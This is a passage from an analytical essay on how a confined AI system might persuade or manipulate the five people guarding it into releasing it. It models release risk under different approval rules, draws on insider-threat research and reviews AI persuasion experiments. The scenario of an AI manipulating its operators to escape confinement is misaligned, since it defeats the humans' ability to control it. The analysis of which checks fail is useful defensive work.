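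A similar issue came up when 80,000 Hours pressed Mercier on day trading, because the interviewer had seen studies suggesting that 90% or more of people lose money at it. Mercier answered that this wasn't gullibility, since the traders already wanted to do it and nobody had to talk them into it. That may be a good defense of his theory, but it isn't very reassuring about the five, who very much want their system to succeed. Vigilance protects people from being pushed into things they don't want, so it may not stop the five from granting a further permission that might bring the success they do want.

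Because the five share their beliefs, a claim that fits one member's views will probably fit everyone's. A laboratory with a more varied staff is more likely to employ someone who thinks the claim sounds wrong.

### A ceiling on persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason for confidence. They think that machines far outperform people at chess because speed matters so much in it, and that few real-world tasks are like that. In many other tasks, they expect a high "irreducible error", meaning unpredictability that no amount of skill removes. For example, nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run. They believe that people are already close to the best possible performance at forecasting political events and at persuasion.

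They accordingly predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They compare AI with human persuaders, who may work as a team and use simple automated tools, but they don't estimate how often either would succeed. If a skilled team could get one of the five to plug in the cable, a system exactly as good as the team could get online the same way, and the prediction would still be correct.

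Narayanan and Kapoor also leave open how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, and the one they name for persuasion is limited patience. That would be a small exception in most settings, but it could be a large one for the five, because the AI can return to a subject every day for years without getting bored or discouraged.

The two authors have good reason to criticise existing tests. In one study of dangerous capabilities, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, while others stood to give up a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity voluntarily, so the study offers little evidence either that an AI could talk somebody into a dangerous act or that the person would refuse.

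*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that events are already proving their prediction wrong. It cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal information about the people it was debating, was more persuasive than human debaters most of the time. It also cites suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, possibly with a chatbot's encouragement. But no one in the debates was asked to act against their own interest. The other cases did involve terrible harm, but the chatbots' part in them is hard to establish, and there was no trained human persuader to compare them with. These examples don't refute the prediction, though they do count against the more comforting idea that people would never do something ruinous because of what a machine told them.

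The reply is stronger on the supposed limit itself. It points out that accuracy in predicting protein structures had levelled off at about 40% before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, and that speed had not been the obstacle. Researchers on that plateau could easily have taken it for the limit of the problem. Human persuaders may be on a similar plateau now, or they may be near the limit of what talking can do. Mercier expects AI to become not much more persuasive than the most charismatic people, but he again relies on attention being scarce, which it isn't for operators at the terminal.

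Even if an AI's ability to manipulate people has a firm limit, that limit might be uncomfortably high. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* deliberately assumes an AI that manipulates people no better than the most skilled human con artist, and still finds serious danger in its speed, memory and planning. That AI has internet access from the start, so the essay doesn't show that a confined one would get out. But a much less skilled con artist got twenty euros out of Mercier, and the five would have to withstand a first-rate one who knew their work intimately and was always there.

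If an AI could manipulate people no better than a human can, that would be very good news for a professional laboratory, because institutions have long had to guard against clever and dishonest people. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on audits, monitoring and "least privilege", under which people get only the access their work requires, rather than on unusually strong-willed operators. Least privilege does not limit access in this team, where all five operators have the administrator password.

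## The case that missing checks, not eloquence, decide the outcome

Banks, casinos and nuclear sites must protect valuable things from the people who look after them, a problem researchers call the insider threat. These researchers assume that some trusted people will fail, often for reasons nobody foresaw, and try to arrange the work so that one failure does little harm. They spend little time on how strong-willed a guard is. If they are right, the five operators should worry less about how well the system talks than about the fact that one member's change of mind is enough to connect it.

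### Planning for a trusted person to fail

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects decades of failures from nuclear plants, intelligence agencies, armies, banks and bodyguard units. In every case where investigators know how thieves obtained nuclear material, insiders took it or helped.

Diamond mines and casinos assume that some employees will steal, and inspect them accordingly. Intelligence agencies and many nuclear organisations see their staff as a carefully screened elite, and often praise their loyalty to keep up morale. Their managers can come to believe that none of their own people would betray them. The five are an extreme example of such an elite, because they did the screening themselves and screened for loyalty.

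Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that background checks don't solve the problem, though security agencies commonly assume they do. According to the guide, checks often miss the signs, and many insiders gave no cause for suspicion until long after they were hired. An operator may likewise have been trustworthy when the five switched the system on, and have talked to it every day for a year since.

Colleagues often notice such a change. In one study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, 97% of the saboteurs had worried a supervisor or coworker beforehand, but their organisations ignored the signs. Reporting a colleague is awkward even in a company with a security office. If one of the five notices that a friend has become oddly fond of the system, they can tell only the other three, who are also friends.

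The part of the guide most relevant to AI is about people who mean no harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines an insider as a kind of adversary, which implies malice. Bunn and Sagan think this definition misses people with more or less decent intentions whose judgement fails, and they quote a security expert who considers careless and complacent employees a bigger threat than malicious ones. Screening for loyalty can't catch somebody who acts on "a distorted vision of the public good". An operator who frees the AI because it has convinced them that the cause requires its release would pass any loyalty test the other four operators could set.

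The guide collects cases of failure, so it can't show how often trusted people fail, and it acknowledges that serious insider problems are relatively rare. Most of its insiders also had motives of their own or acted under threats, and none gave in to something they were guarding. But the remedy doesn't depend on the motive. A vault that takes two people to open stays shut when only one wants to open it, whether that person is greedy, frightened or honestly mistaken.

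### What each check prevents

*Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005) lists separation of duties second among its basic practices, after training. It also advises extra caution with system administrators, which all five operators are.

Equipment can enforce separation of duties. The crew of an American Minuteman nuclear missile keep their authentication codes in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one. The slots for the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to reach both. Even an officer who has become completely convinced that the missile should be launched can't do it alone.

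A promise to act jointly is much weaker than the missile crew's arrangement. If the five agreed to a two-person rule but each kept the full administrator password, the rule would restrain only the members who still wanted to follow it, and a member the system had won over would be the most likely to break it. To get the same protection as the missile crew, they would have to divide the password so that nobody knew all of it.

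Bunn (2004) points out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that a small group may not have enough people for a two-person rule. Russian guards of nuclear weapons use a three-person rule. In a team of five operators, keeping two people at the terminal around the clock would take about 67 hours a week from each operator, and keeping three there would take about 101. The team could switch the terminal off at night. It could also let people talk to the system alone and require two people only for changes to its restrictions. That would prevent one operator from releasing the system alone, but it would not prevent the private conversations that might lead to a release.

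Rotating operators limits how much trust or attachment can build up between an operator and the system, and it brings in someone new to review what the last operator allowed. But a replacement from the same circle probably holds the same beliefs, so rotation offers little protection against an argument that would appeal to the whole group.

An outside reviewer can stop a mistake that everyone in the group is making, but only if the reviewer can block a change, for instance by holding part of the password. A reviewer who only receives a monthly report would learn about the AI's release after it happened.

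### The risk with five operators

A simple model shows how much the rule for release matters. Its numbers are all unmeasured assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

Suppose the system talks to all five operators and has a 0.1 chance of winning over each one, by persuasion or manipulation, over the whole project. Suppose also that the operators are independent, so if one gives in, the others are no more likely to.

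If any one of five operators can release the system, it stays confined only if all five hold firm. If each has a 90% chance of holding firm, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 0.9^5, or 59%, which leaves a 41% risk of release.

If two must agree, the group also survives when exactly one member gives in. The probability of that is 5 × 0.1 × 0.9^4, or 33%, so the risk falls to 8%. If all five must agree, the risk is 0.1^5, or 0.001%.

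The system is equally eloquent in all three cases. To reduce the risk from 41% to 8% while still letting anyone act alone, each of the five operators' chance of being won over would have to fall about sixfold, from 0.1 to 0.017. Training seems unlikely to achieve this, whereas dividing a password might take the team an afternoon.

The advantage depends on how persuasive the system is:

| Assumed chance of winning over each operator | Any one can release | Two must agree | All five must agree |
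|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| 0.1 | 41% | 8% | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 81% | 3% |
| 0.9 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 59% |

A two-person rule cuts the risk by a factor of 50 in the top row but hardly at all in the bottom one. Checks therefore matter far more than eloquence if the system resembles a good human con artist, as Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction suggests. If Yudkowsky is right that a sufficiently capable system could win over almost anyone who talks to it, no voting rule will protect a group whose members all do so.

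Dividing the roles can lower the risk further. In the calculation above, any two members can release the system, so it has ten possible pairs to work on. Suppose instead that one particular member must approve every change, and any of the other four may propose one. The system then has to persuade the approver and at least one of the others, and the probability of that is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9^4), or 3.4%. The risk would fall again if the approver never used the terminal.

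*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies the same formula to a more general problem. Several people can each take a step that affects everybody, and each honestly estimates whether it would do good. A harmful step still happens if just one of them overestimates its value enough to think it good. In the paper's model, the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, so when the step's true value is −1, each person has a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four people and 58% with five.

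Nobody in that model is selfish, biased or under any influence. Manipulation would make matters worse by raising the estimates, and the system would only have to raise the highest one past the threshold.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should use a stricter standard than they would alone. In one version of the model, where good and bad steps are equally likely, two people should act only if a step looks better than 0.54 on the same scale, and four people only if it looks better than 1. The five could adopt such a standard without changing any passwords, but they would have to apply it themselves when the system had already made a release look like an excellent idea.

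### The price of unanimity

Requiring all five members to agree does almost perfectly in the table, but it would be very frustrating to work under. Most of the system's requests may be reasonable, such as for a new data set or a repair. If each member wrongly refuses one good request in ten, and they judge independently, 41% of good requests won't get all five signatures. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, because one overly pessimistic person can block something worthwhile. With a two-person rule, fewer than one good request in 2,000 would fail under the same assumptions.

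An overly strict rule is also likely to be short-lived. Bunn and Sagan found that people bend security rules to meet deadlines, avoid inconvenience and stay on good terms with colleagues, and that they tend to ignore rules they consider senseless. They quote an estimate that at least 30% of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or harmful. After the fifth member has held up the work ten times for no good reason, the other four will probably find a way to manage without that signature. A two-person rule is less safe in theory, but the team might still be following it after a year.

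Even a rule that everyone follows can lose much of its value if people stop reading what they sign. Sagan calls this social shirking, in which people take less care when they believe somebody else is doing the job. In an earlier paper on nuclear guards, he assumed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off each guard's effectiveness. With those numbers, five guards together are 56% effective, less than one guard alone.

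Bunn replied that the result depends heavily on how each additional guard is assumed to affect the others. If each one instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85, five guards are 92% effective, and with a multiplier of 0.95 they are 99% effective. He said there was no public data on which assumption is closest to reality, and recommended collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already run.

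Shirking would greatly increase the risk for the five. If colleagues sign without reading half the time when a member the system has won over asks them to countersign, the risk under the two-person rule rises from 8% to about 25%. Close friends may be especially likely to sign this way, since asking for an explanation can feel like an accusation.

### What happens when the five think alike

Independence is the model's least realistic assumption. The five have the same beliefs, read the same things and discuss the system over dinner. So suppose that half the time they share one judgement, which the system sways with probability 0.1, and the other half they judge independently. For comparison, the last column below assumes they always share one judgement.

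| Rule for release | Independent | Shared half the time | Always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one can release | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| Two must agree | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 5% | 10% |

Shared judgement makes the unanimous rule about 5,000 times less safe, because half the time the five signatures reflect a single judgement. Yet it makes the group safer when any one member can act alone.

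This happens because the system wins over the same average number of people in every column, 0.5 (5 × 0.1), and closeness only changes how the failures are grouped. Independent members mostly fail one at a time, so it is more likely that somebody gives in. Members who think alike either all give in or all hold firm, so failure is less likely but total when it happens. Closeness therefore helps the group when one failure is enough for the system to succeed, and hurts it when all five are necessary.

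Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* illustrates a similar distinction with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. Adding engines makes it less likely that the plane will lose all its power, but more likely that at least one engine will catch fire and bring the plane down. Similarly, an additional operator serves as a backup if they must countersign, but becomes another possible point of failure if they can act alone.

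Ghaffarzadegan also simulated what happens when managers keep hiring guards in response to a threat. Security improves for a while and then gets worse before it reaches the target, because each recruit might be an infiltrator and the capacity to supervise them stays the same. The equations are assumptions, so the simulation can't predict when this would happen at a real site. It suggests that the five should be careful about recruiting more operators if each will get the full password.

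Bostrom and colleagues recommend sharing information and reasoning as a first defence against the unilateralist's curse. If everyone arrives at the same estimate, no overconfident outlier can act on a private mistake, which is much the same reason that the any-one risk falls in the table. Agreement removes the extra danger of having several people, but the shared estimate can still be wrong.

The five shouldn't take much comfort from being in the table's top row, because the table fixes each member's chance of giving in at 0.1 however close the group becomes. A shared ideology might raise or lower that chance. If it doubled the chance to 0.2, the risk of at least one member giving in would be 44% with half-shared judgement, slightly more than for five independent people at 0.1. The research on closed groups is relevant to whether a shared ideology raises or lowers the chance.

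The operators also influence one another after the system has spoken to them. In the independent model, if at least one member has given in, there is a 20% chance that another has too. If a convinced member's arguments raised that chance to 50%, the risk under the two-person rule would increase from 8% to 20%, even if the system said nothing more.

Security planners tend to overlook the risk that several insiders will fail together. In a survey of nuclear security experts that Bunn and Sagan cite, most considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of several insiders acting together. Yet conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database. People can also fail together without conspiring. In 2004, thieves in Northern Ireland allegedly got into a bank vault that required two managers by kidnapping both managers' families.

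An outside check would help most here. Suppose a reviewer must approve every loosening, has a 0.1 chance of wrongly agreeing, and judges independently of the group. With half-shared judgement, the risk falls from 9% to 0.9% when two members must agree, and from 5% to 0.5% when all five must. If the group instead recruited more believers and required everyone to agree, the risk would stay at 5% however many joined, because the newcomers would give in whenever the others did.

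### When rotation helps

The model does not yet include time. Suppose, again purely as an assumption, that an operator has a 0.5% chance of giving in during the first month of contact with the system, and that this chance rises by half a percentage point each month, reaching 6% in the twelfth. An operator who works alone for a year then has a 33% chance of giving in at some point.

If three operators serve four months each, no one's monthly risk exceeds 2%, and the total risk for the year is 14%. The system still has someone to talk to for the same twelve months, but no operator reaches the later months of service, when most of the danger occurs.

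Rotation helps only if contact makes people easier to win over. If the monthly risk is a constant 2%, the yearly total is about 22% whether one operator serves all year or twelve serve a month each. Rotation can even increase the risk if some people are easier to persuade than others. Suppose one person in ten would give in almost at once and the rest never would. A single operator chosen at random carries a 10% risk, while three in succession carry a 27% risk, because the system has three chances to meet someone who would give in.

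The risk may rise over time as the operator gets used to the system, a record of accurate answers builds up, and the system learns what the operator cares about. It may instead fall if the operator becomes bored with the system or learns to recognise its habits. In that case, the newest operator would be the most vulnerable, and the group should avoid changing operators. Nobody has run the experiment that would settle this for a confined AI.

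The five could take turns, since they all already know how to do the work. At the moment they all use the terminal every day, which gives an 86% chance that at least one of them gives in within a year, under the rising-risk assumption and with independent judgement. If three of them took turns and the other two were kept away, the chance would fall to 14%.

However, they would eventually run out of fresh people. If all five took turns of four months, the first would be back at the terminal after 20 months. If the effect of contact had worn off by then, the cycle could start again. If it hadn't, that person's monthly risk would start at 2.5% and climb from there. The system could also resume where it left off with each operator if it kept its notes about them.

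### Whether a secretive group could build such checks

The five might accept all of this and still feel unable to act on it. Governments and rivals would like to know about what they have built, and checks involve records, procedures and other people.

*The terrorist's dilemma* (2013), by the political scientist Jacob Shapiro, examines this problem in its harshest form. It covers how violent underground groups control their own members, and whether the tools they use for this make them easier to catch. Shapiro concludes, according to a review by Marone (2014), that such groups face an inescapable trade-off. Leaders have to delegate, and the people they delegate to don't always do what the leaders want. Supervising them requires messages, accounts and meetings, any of which might lead the police to the group.

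The five could have this problem even if they are all equally devoted to the cause. In Shapiro's theory, delegation would be harmless if every member were perfectly committed and had the same information as the leaders. But Shapiro's earlier paper, *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* (2008), explains that people who want exactly the same thing will still disagree about what to do if they receive different information. The system talks privately with each of the five every day, so it can give them different information, and they may come to want different courses of action without anyone becoming less loyal.

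Underground groups keep a surprising amount of paperwork. *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2012) draws on 90 memoirs by former members of 32 such groups since 1880. Of these memoirs, 57 describe serious trouble between leaders and members who wanted different things, and 25 describe monitoring that could have helped the authorities. The Polish underground in Warsaw had an audit department. The Irgun, a Jewish underground group in British-ruled Palestine, kept detailed records of the weapons that soldiers gave it. In the late 1990s, al-Qaeda's military commander rebuked an explosives expert for drawing 75,000 rupees for his family's air tickets, booking seats that cost 40,000 and keeping the rest.

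So secrecy evidently doesn't make internal discipline impossible. Shapiro and Siegel think their figures probably understate how common it was, because people who write about their years underground tend to leave out the bookkeeping. But keeping records could be very dangerous. In 1986 the French police found documents belonging to the Basque group ETA in a chair factory and used them in a series of damaging raids. A year later they caught an ETA leader carrying a chart of how the group was organised.

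Some groups may have escaped the trade-off. Between 1976 and 1979 the Provisional IRA, the main republican armed group in Northern Ireland, reorganised itself into cells and set up an internal security squad. Shapiro concedes that it became more secure and more efficient without losing much control, which appears to contradict his theory. He answers that the IRA had adopted a new way of organising and that such innovations are rare. Marone reasonably asks what was new about it and whether such innovations really are rare. If the IRA found an arrangement that loosened the trade-off, the five might find one too.

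It is less clear that these groups had the kind of checks that the five lack. Al-Qaeda in Iraq's successor required two signatures for every payment, but both were the recipient's, one for receiving the money and one to show how he had spent it. The signatures created a record that somebody could inspect later, and they may have deterred theft, but unlike a two-person rule, they didn't stop anyone from acting alone. Most of the controls in the memoirs likewise let leaders watch their subordinates. They did little to restrain a leader who had made a mistake, and the five have no leader to watch them.

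The trade-off also affects some checks much more than others. A terrorist leader has to send instructions across a country where the police may intercept them, but the five work in the same building. They can split a password between them without sending a message that someone could intercept, and they can keep a log of who approved what in the same room as the system. Secrecy is therefore a weak reason for not having a two-person rule.

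A record of approvals would also help the five discipline members. Shapiro and Siegel use a mathematical model to show that leaders with only a few possible members can't simply dismiss the bad ones, because they may have nobody better to replace them with. They have to discipline people and then use them again, which works only if somebody remembers what each person did. The five could take a member off the terminal for two months after a careless approval and then let them return. Without a log, they would be relying on the memories of friends who would rather forget the mistake.

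Rotating in people from outside the five would be riskier, because every recruit is another person who might talk. Shapiro and Siegel observe that few people are willing to join such groups, even among those who believe deeply in the cause, and that recruiting always carries a security risk. The outside check would threaten their secrecy most, because a reviewer who knew enough to judge whether to loosen the AI's confinement would also know enough to expose them.

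## How far the persuasion experiments apply to people who guard an AI

The calculations about release rules used an assumed figure for the system's chance of winning over each operator, because nobody has measured it. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers pay members of the public to talk with an AI and check whether their opinions or actions change. These participants aren't guarding the AI, and most of them discuss politics, but they exchange text with a capable system, as the five operators do in their routine work.

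### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI and skilled people persuade, using four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. They registered their plans before collecting the data. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, talked by text with a person or an AI that was trying to raise the rating, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

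| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could easily be due to chance.

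The debaters took 95 seconds to write about 54 words per reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers then limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can put into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and the number of claims correlated closely with persuasion for both humans and AIs. False claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants' sense that their partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were false.

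The five could apply this result by capping the length and speed of the system's replies. But the cap would only make the system as persuasive as a coached champion debater, who still moves people by nearly ten points. It would also be a nuisance, since 50 words is rarely enough for a useful report on a week's research.

The fourth experiment tested an action, donating to charity. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

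Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. When the donors received another pound after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably influenced what they did with it.

### Open and covert persuasion

A system that wanted more reach might prefer to argue for it covertly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion in an experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

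Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

The covert condition is the experiment most like working with a confined system, because the persuasion is scattered through weeks of useful work. Its tiny effect is good news for the five operators. However, most people probably have little reason to mention an economic policy to a chatbot, whereas the five will run into their own restrictions whenever a task needs more data or newer software, so the system would have far more natural openings for persuasion.

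*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes another covert experiment, which had a very different result. Researchers in Zurich ran accounts with posts written by GPT-4o on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people share their opinions and invite others to argue against them. The accounts appear to have been better at changing minds than about 98% of the forum's real users. They also lied freely about who was writing, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. The researchers scrapped the study after a backlash.

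The two results are compatible. The Reddit users had asked for counterarguments and knew they were reading one, though they didn't know they were talking to an AI. In the eight-week study, people knew they were using an AI but not that it was trying to change their minds. A direct argument seems much more effective than a hidden agenda, at least for now, and is much easier for an operator to notice.

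### How laboratories test for harmful manipulation

AI developers have begun to run their own tests. The most detailed account is *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third of them read cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the subject with the model, which had secret instructions to favour one side. For half of these participants, the instructions also required specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the other half, they prohibited deceiving or inventing misinformation. Afterwards the participants could act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition or by putting some of their bonus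 into the investment.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use such tactics, and 8.8% did when it was given only the secret goal. The version told to manipulate was no better at changing opinions on policy or getting signatures, though both versions did better than the cards. On investments, both also led more people to stake real money than the cards did. On supplements, only the version told to manipulate changed more people's minds than the cards did, and neither version significantly affected what people did next.

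Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a laboratory has to measure separately how often a model tries to manipulate people and how often it succeeds. They acknowledge that their success measure counts everyone who changed, whether the model manipulated them or gave them decent reasons.

The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A laboratory can't ethically cause such harm, so the participants in DeepMind's test risked a few dollars at most. The results also varied by country, with India differing from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Since the findings don't carry over reliably between countries, they may carry over even less well to five people who have organised their lives around a cause.

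Other laboratory tests have measured how persuasive written arguments are. According to Linch, OpenAI had contractors rate arguments in the style of ChangeMyView, and GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile of human contributors. Anthropic found in 2024 that Claude 3 was roughly as persuasive as people. These tests probably understate how persuasive an AI could be in conversation with an operator. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single message from the same model.

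GPT-4o scored in the 78th percentile in OpenAI's test and the 98th on the real forum, which could also mean that laboratory tests miss some of a model's ability. But the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the contractors in OpenAI's test graded arguments, while the forum users decided whether an argument had changed their minds.

A group couldn't learn how persuasive its own system was from tests of other systems. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive overall than standard campaign advertisements, but they differed a good deal from one another, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. The group would have to test its own system on outsiders, which would mean letting it talk to more people. None of these laboratory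 tests has the model ask for more access from someone who can grant it.

### Why the effect is hard to find outside the laboratory

In the autumn of 2026, several writers asked why AI systems that can outargue champion debaters have had so little visible effect on public life.

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that getting somebody's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which considers both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. Once the cost of reaching people is included, an AI campaign would spend $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary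 methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign, but it is modest for a technology that is supposed to be more persuasive than any human.

Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, defines persuasion much more broadly than the experiments do, to include deception, building relationships and mass influence. By that definition, Linch's best guess is that current AI is between a typical person and a typical professional in persuasiveness. The experiments suggest the upper end of that range or higher, but Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved in the world. Linch also points out that a donation of less than a pound may be weak evidence about the donations charities depend on.

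Karthik Tadepalli, the most sceptical, looks at the November 2026 American midterm elections in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending but lost badly, and the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in important races. Foreign influence campaigns have done no better. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread.

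The election result is weak evidence, because advertisements made with AI are still advertisements and the Republicans might have lost by more without theirs. The best figure in the essay comes from a campaign that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied, and 10% to 20% of those kept texting for an hour or more. Tadepalli concludes that experiments are "easy-mode persuasion", because the participants have agreed to pay attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly and trust the AI by default.

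Even if all three writers are right about elections, that is little reassurance for the five operators. The main obstacle to persuasion that the writers identify is getting people to listen, and the operators already listen to the AI.

### Operators have to listen

Of every 1,000 voters the campaign texted, about 17 replied, and two or three stayed for an hour. If the conversation had changed the minds of one in ten people who took part, the campaign would have changed fewer than two minds per 1,000 voters texted. If all 1,000 had taken part, an equally persuasive conversation would have changed 100 minds, almost 60 times as many.

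The five operators read what their system writes every day, so they are much more like participants in a persuasion experiment than like voters, who can ignore messages on their phones. This puts them at much greater risk of being manipulated. If AI persuasion fails in elections mainly because people ignore it, that failure is very weak evidence that it would fail with people who can't ignore it.

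The rest of the sceptics' case is stronger. The five do have firm views about their system, and they don't trust its goals. But firm views may protect them less than expected. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes an experiment on American voters in which about six minutes with a chatbot moved support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, and even strong partisans shifted.

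An operator who still believes in confinement might also loosen a particular restriction if they become a little less sure that it is worth the trouble. In the experiments reported in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, though the AI failed to make people more confident when it tried.

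### Operators have had a warning

Most participants in these experiments have no reason to be suspicious, whereas the five confine their system because they already distrust it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some of their 3,208 participants, just before a conversation, that AI models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in opinion by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

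As a rough guide, suppose that constant suspicion halved each operator's chance of giving in, from the assumed 10% to 5%. If any of the five could release the AI alone, the risk of release would fall from 41% to 23%. A two-person rule would reduce the risk more than constant suspicion would.

It could also be too generous, because the participants read the warning minutes before they talked to the AI. The five warned themselves when they built the system, and may think about that warning less after a year of helpful answers. Telling participants which side the AI would argue for added no significant protection, so the five may gain little from knowing that their system would probably argue for more access. Orchinik and Rand also caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs than for political opinions, and many of the system's requests would rest on factual claims.

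The five may also be easier to persuade because they know they are talking to an AI. Geoff Tomaino, who studies consumer behaviour, ran experiments with a colleague in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed their partner was human while others knew it was an AI. Tomaino (2026) explains in *From People to Prompts* that people argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI, and were more persuaded as a result. They believed the AI's opinions were fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change them.

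Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments with similar results, in which people were more open to an opposing message when they thought an AI had written it. The participants in Hackenburg's experiments did not know whether their partners were AIs. If they had known, the AI's lead might have been larger.

The five may not be reluctant to argue with their system, since they can retrain it and have no reason to think its opinions are fixed. They might even enjoy it. Suspicion probably protects them more than any reluctance to argue harms them, but the protection is partial and lasts only as long as they stay suspicious.

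### Months of conversation

The experiments mostly measure the effect of one short conversation, while an operator might have hundreds. This makes the operator's position worse if the effects add up.

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and their colleagues, a conversation shifted people's views by around 10 points, and between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. Suppose an operator had one such conversation a week, each was as effective as the first, and each one's effect faded at a steady rate to 40% after a month. The total shift would level off at a little over 50 points, enough to take someone from firm opposition to mild support.

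People seem to become harder for an AI to persuade as they spend more time with it. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues had people take a quiz while a partner, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. Clark reports in *Import AI 414* that the 1,242 participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, and the human partners could earn one for being persuasive. Claude was better than the human partners at steering people, including towards wrong answers. But its influence weakened as the quiz went on, perhaps because people came to recognise its style.

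People who had resisted the AI once when it was trying to mislead them were much less likely to go along with it later, while human persuaders saw no such drop. This is encouraging because it suggests that an operator who catches the system in one lie will become much harder to persuade. Eight weeks of covert argument also had only a tiny effect, which is evidence against a steady build-up of influence.

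All the quiz takers, however, faced a persuader from the first question. On present evidence, long exposure to obvious persuasion makes people more resistant. But a confined system could give accurate, useful answers for months before it asked for anything, and none of these experiments tests how people would respond to a request after that. Hackenburg and his colleagues also note that their participants and persuaders were strangers, and that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective.

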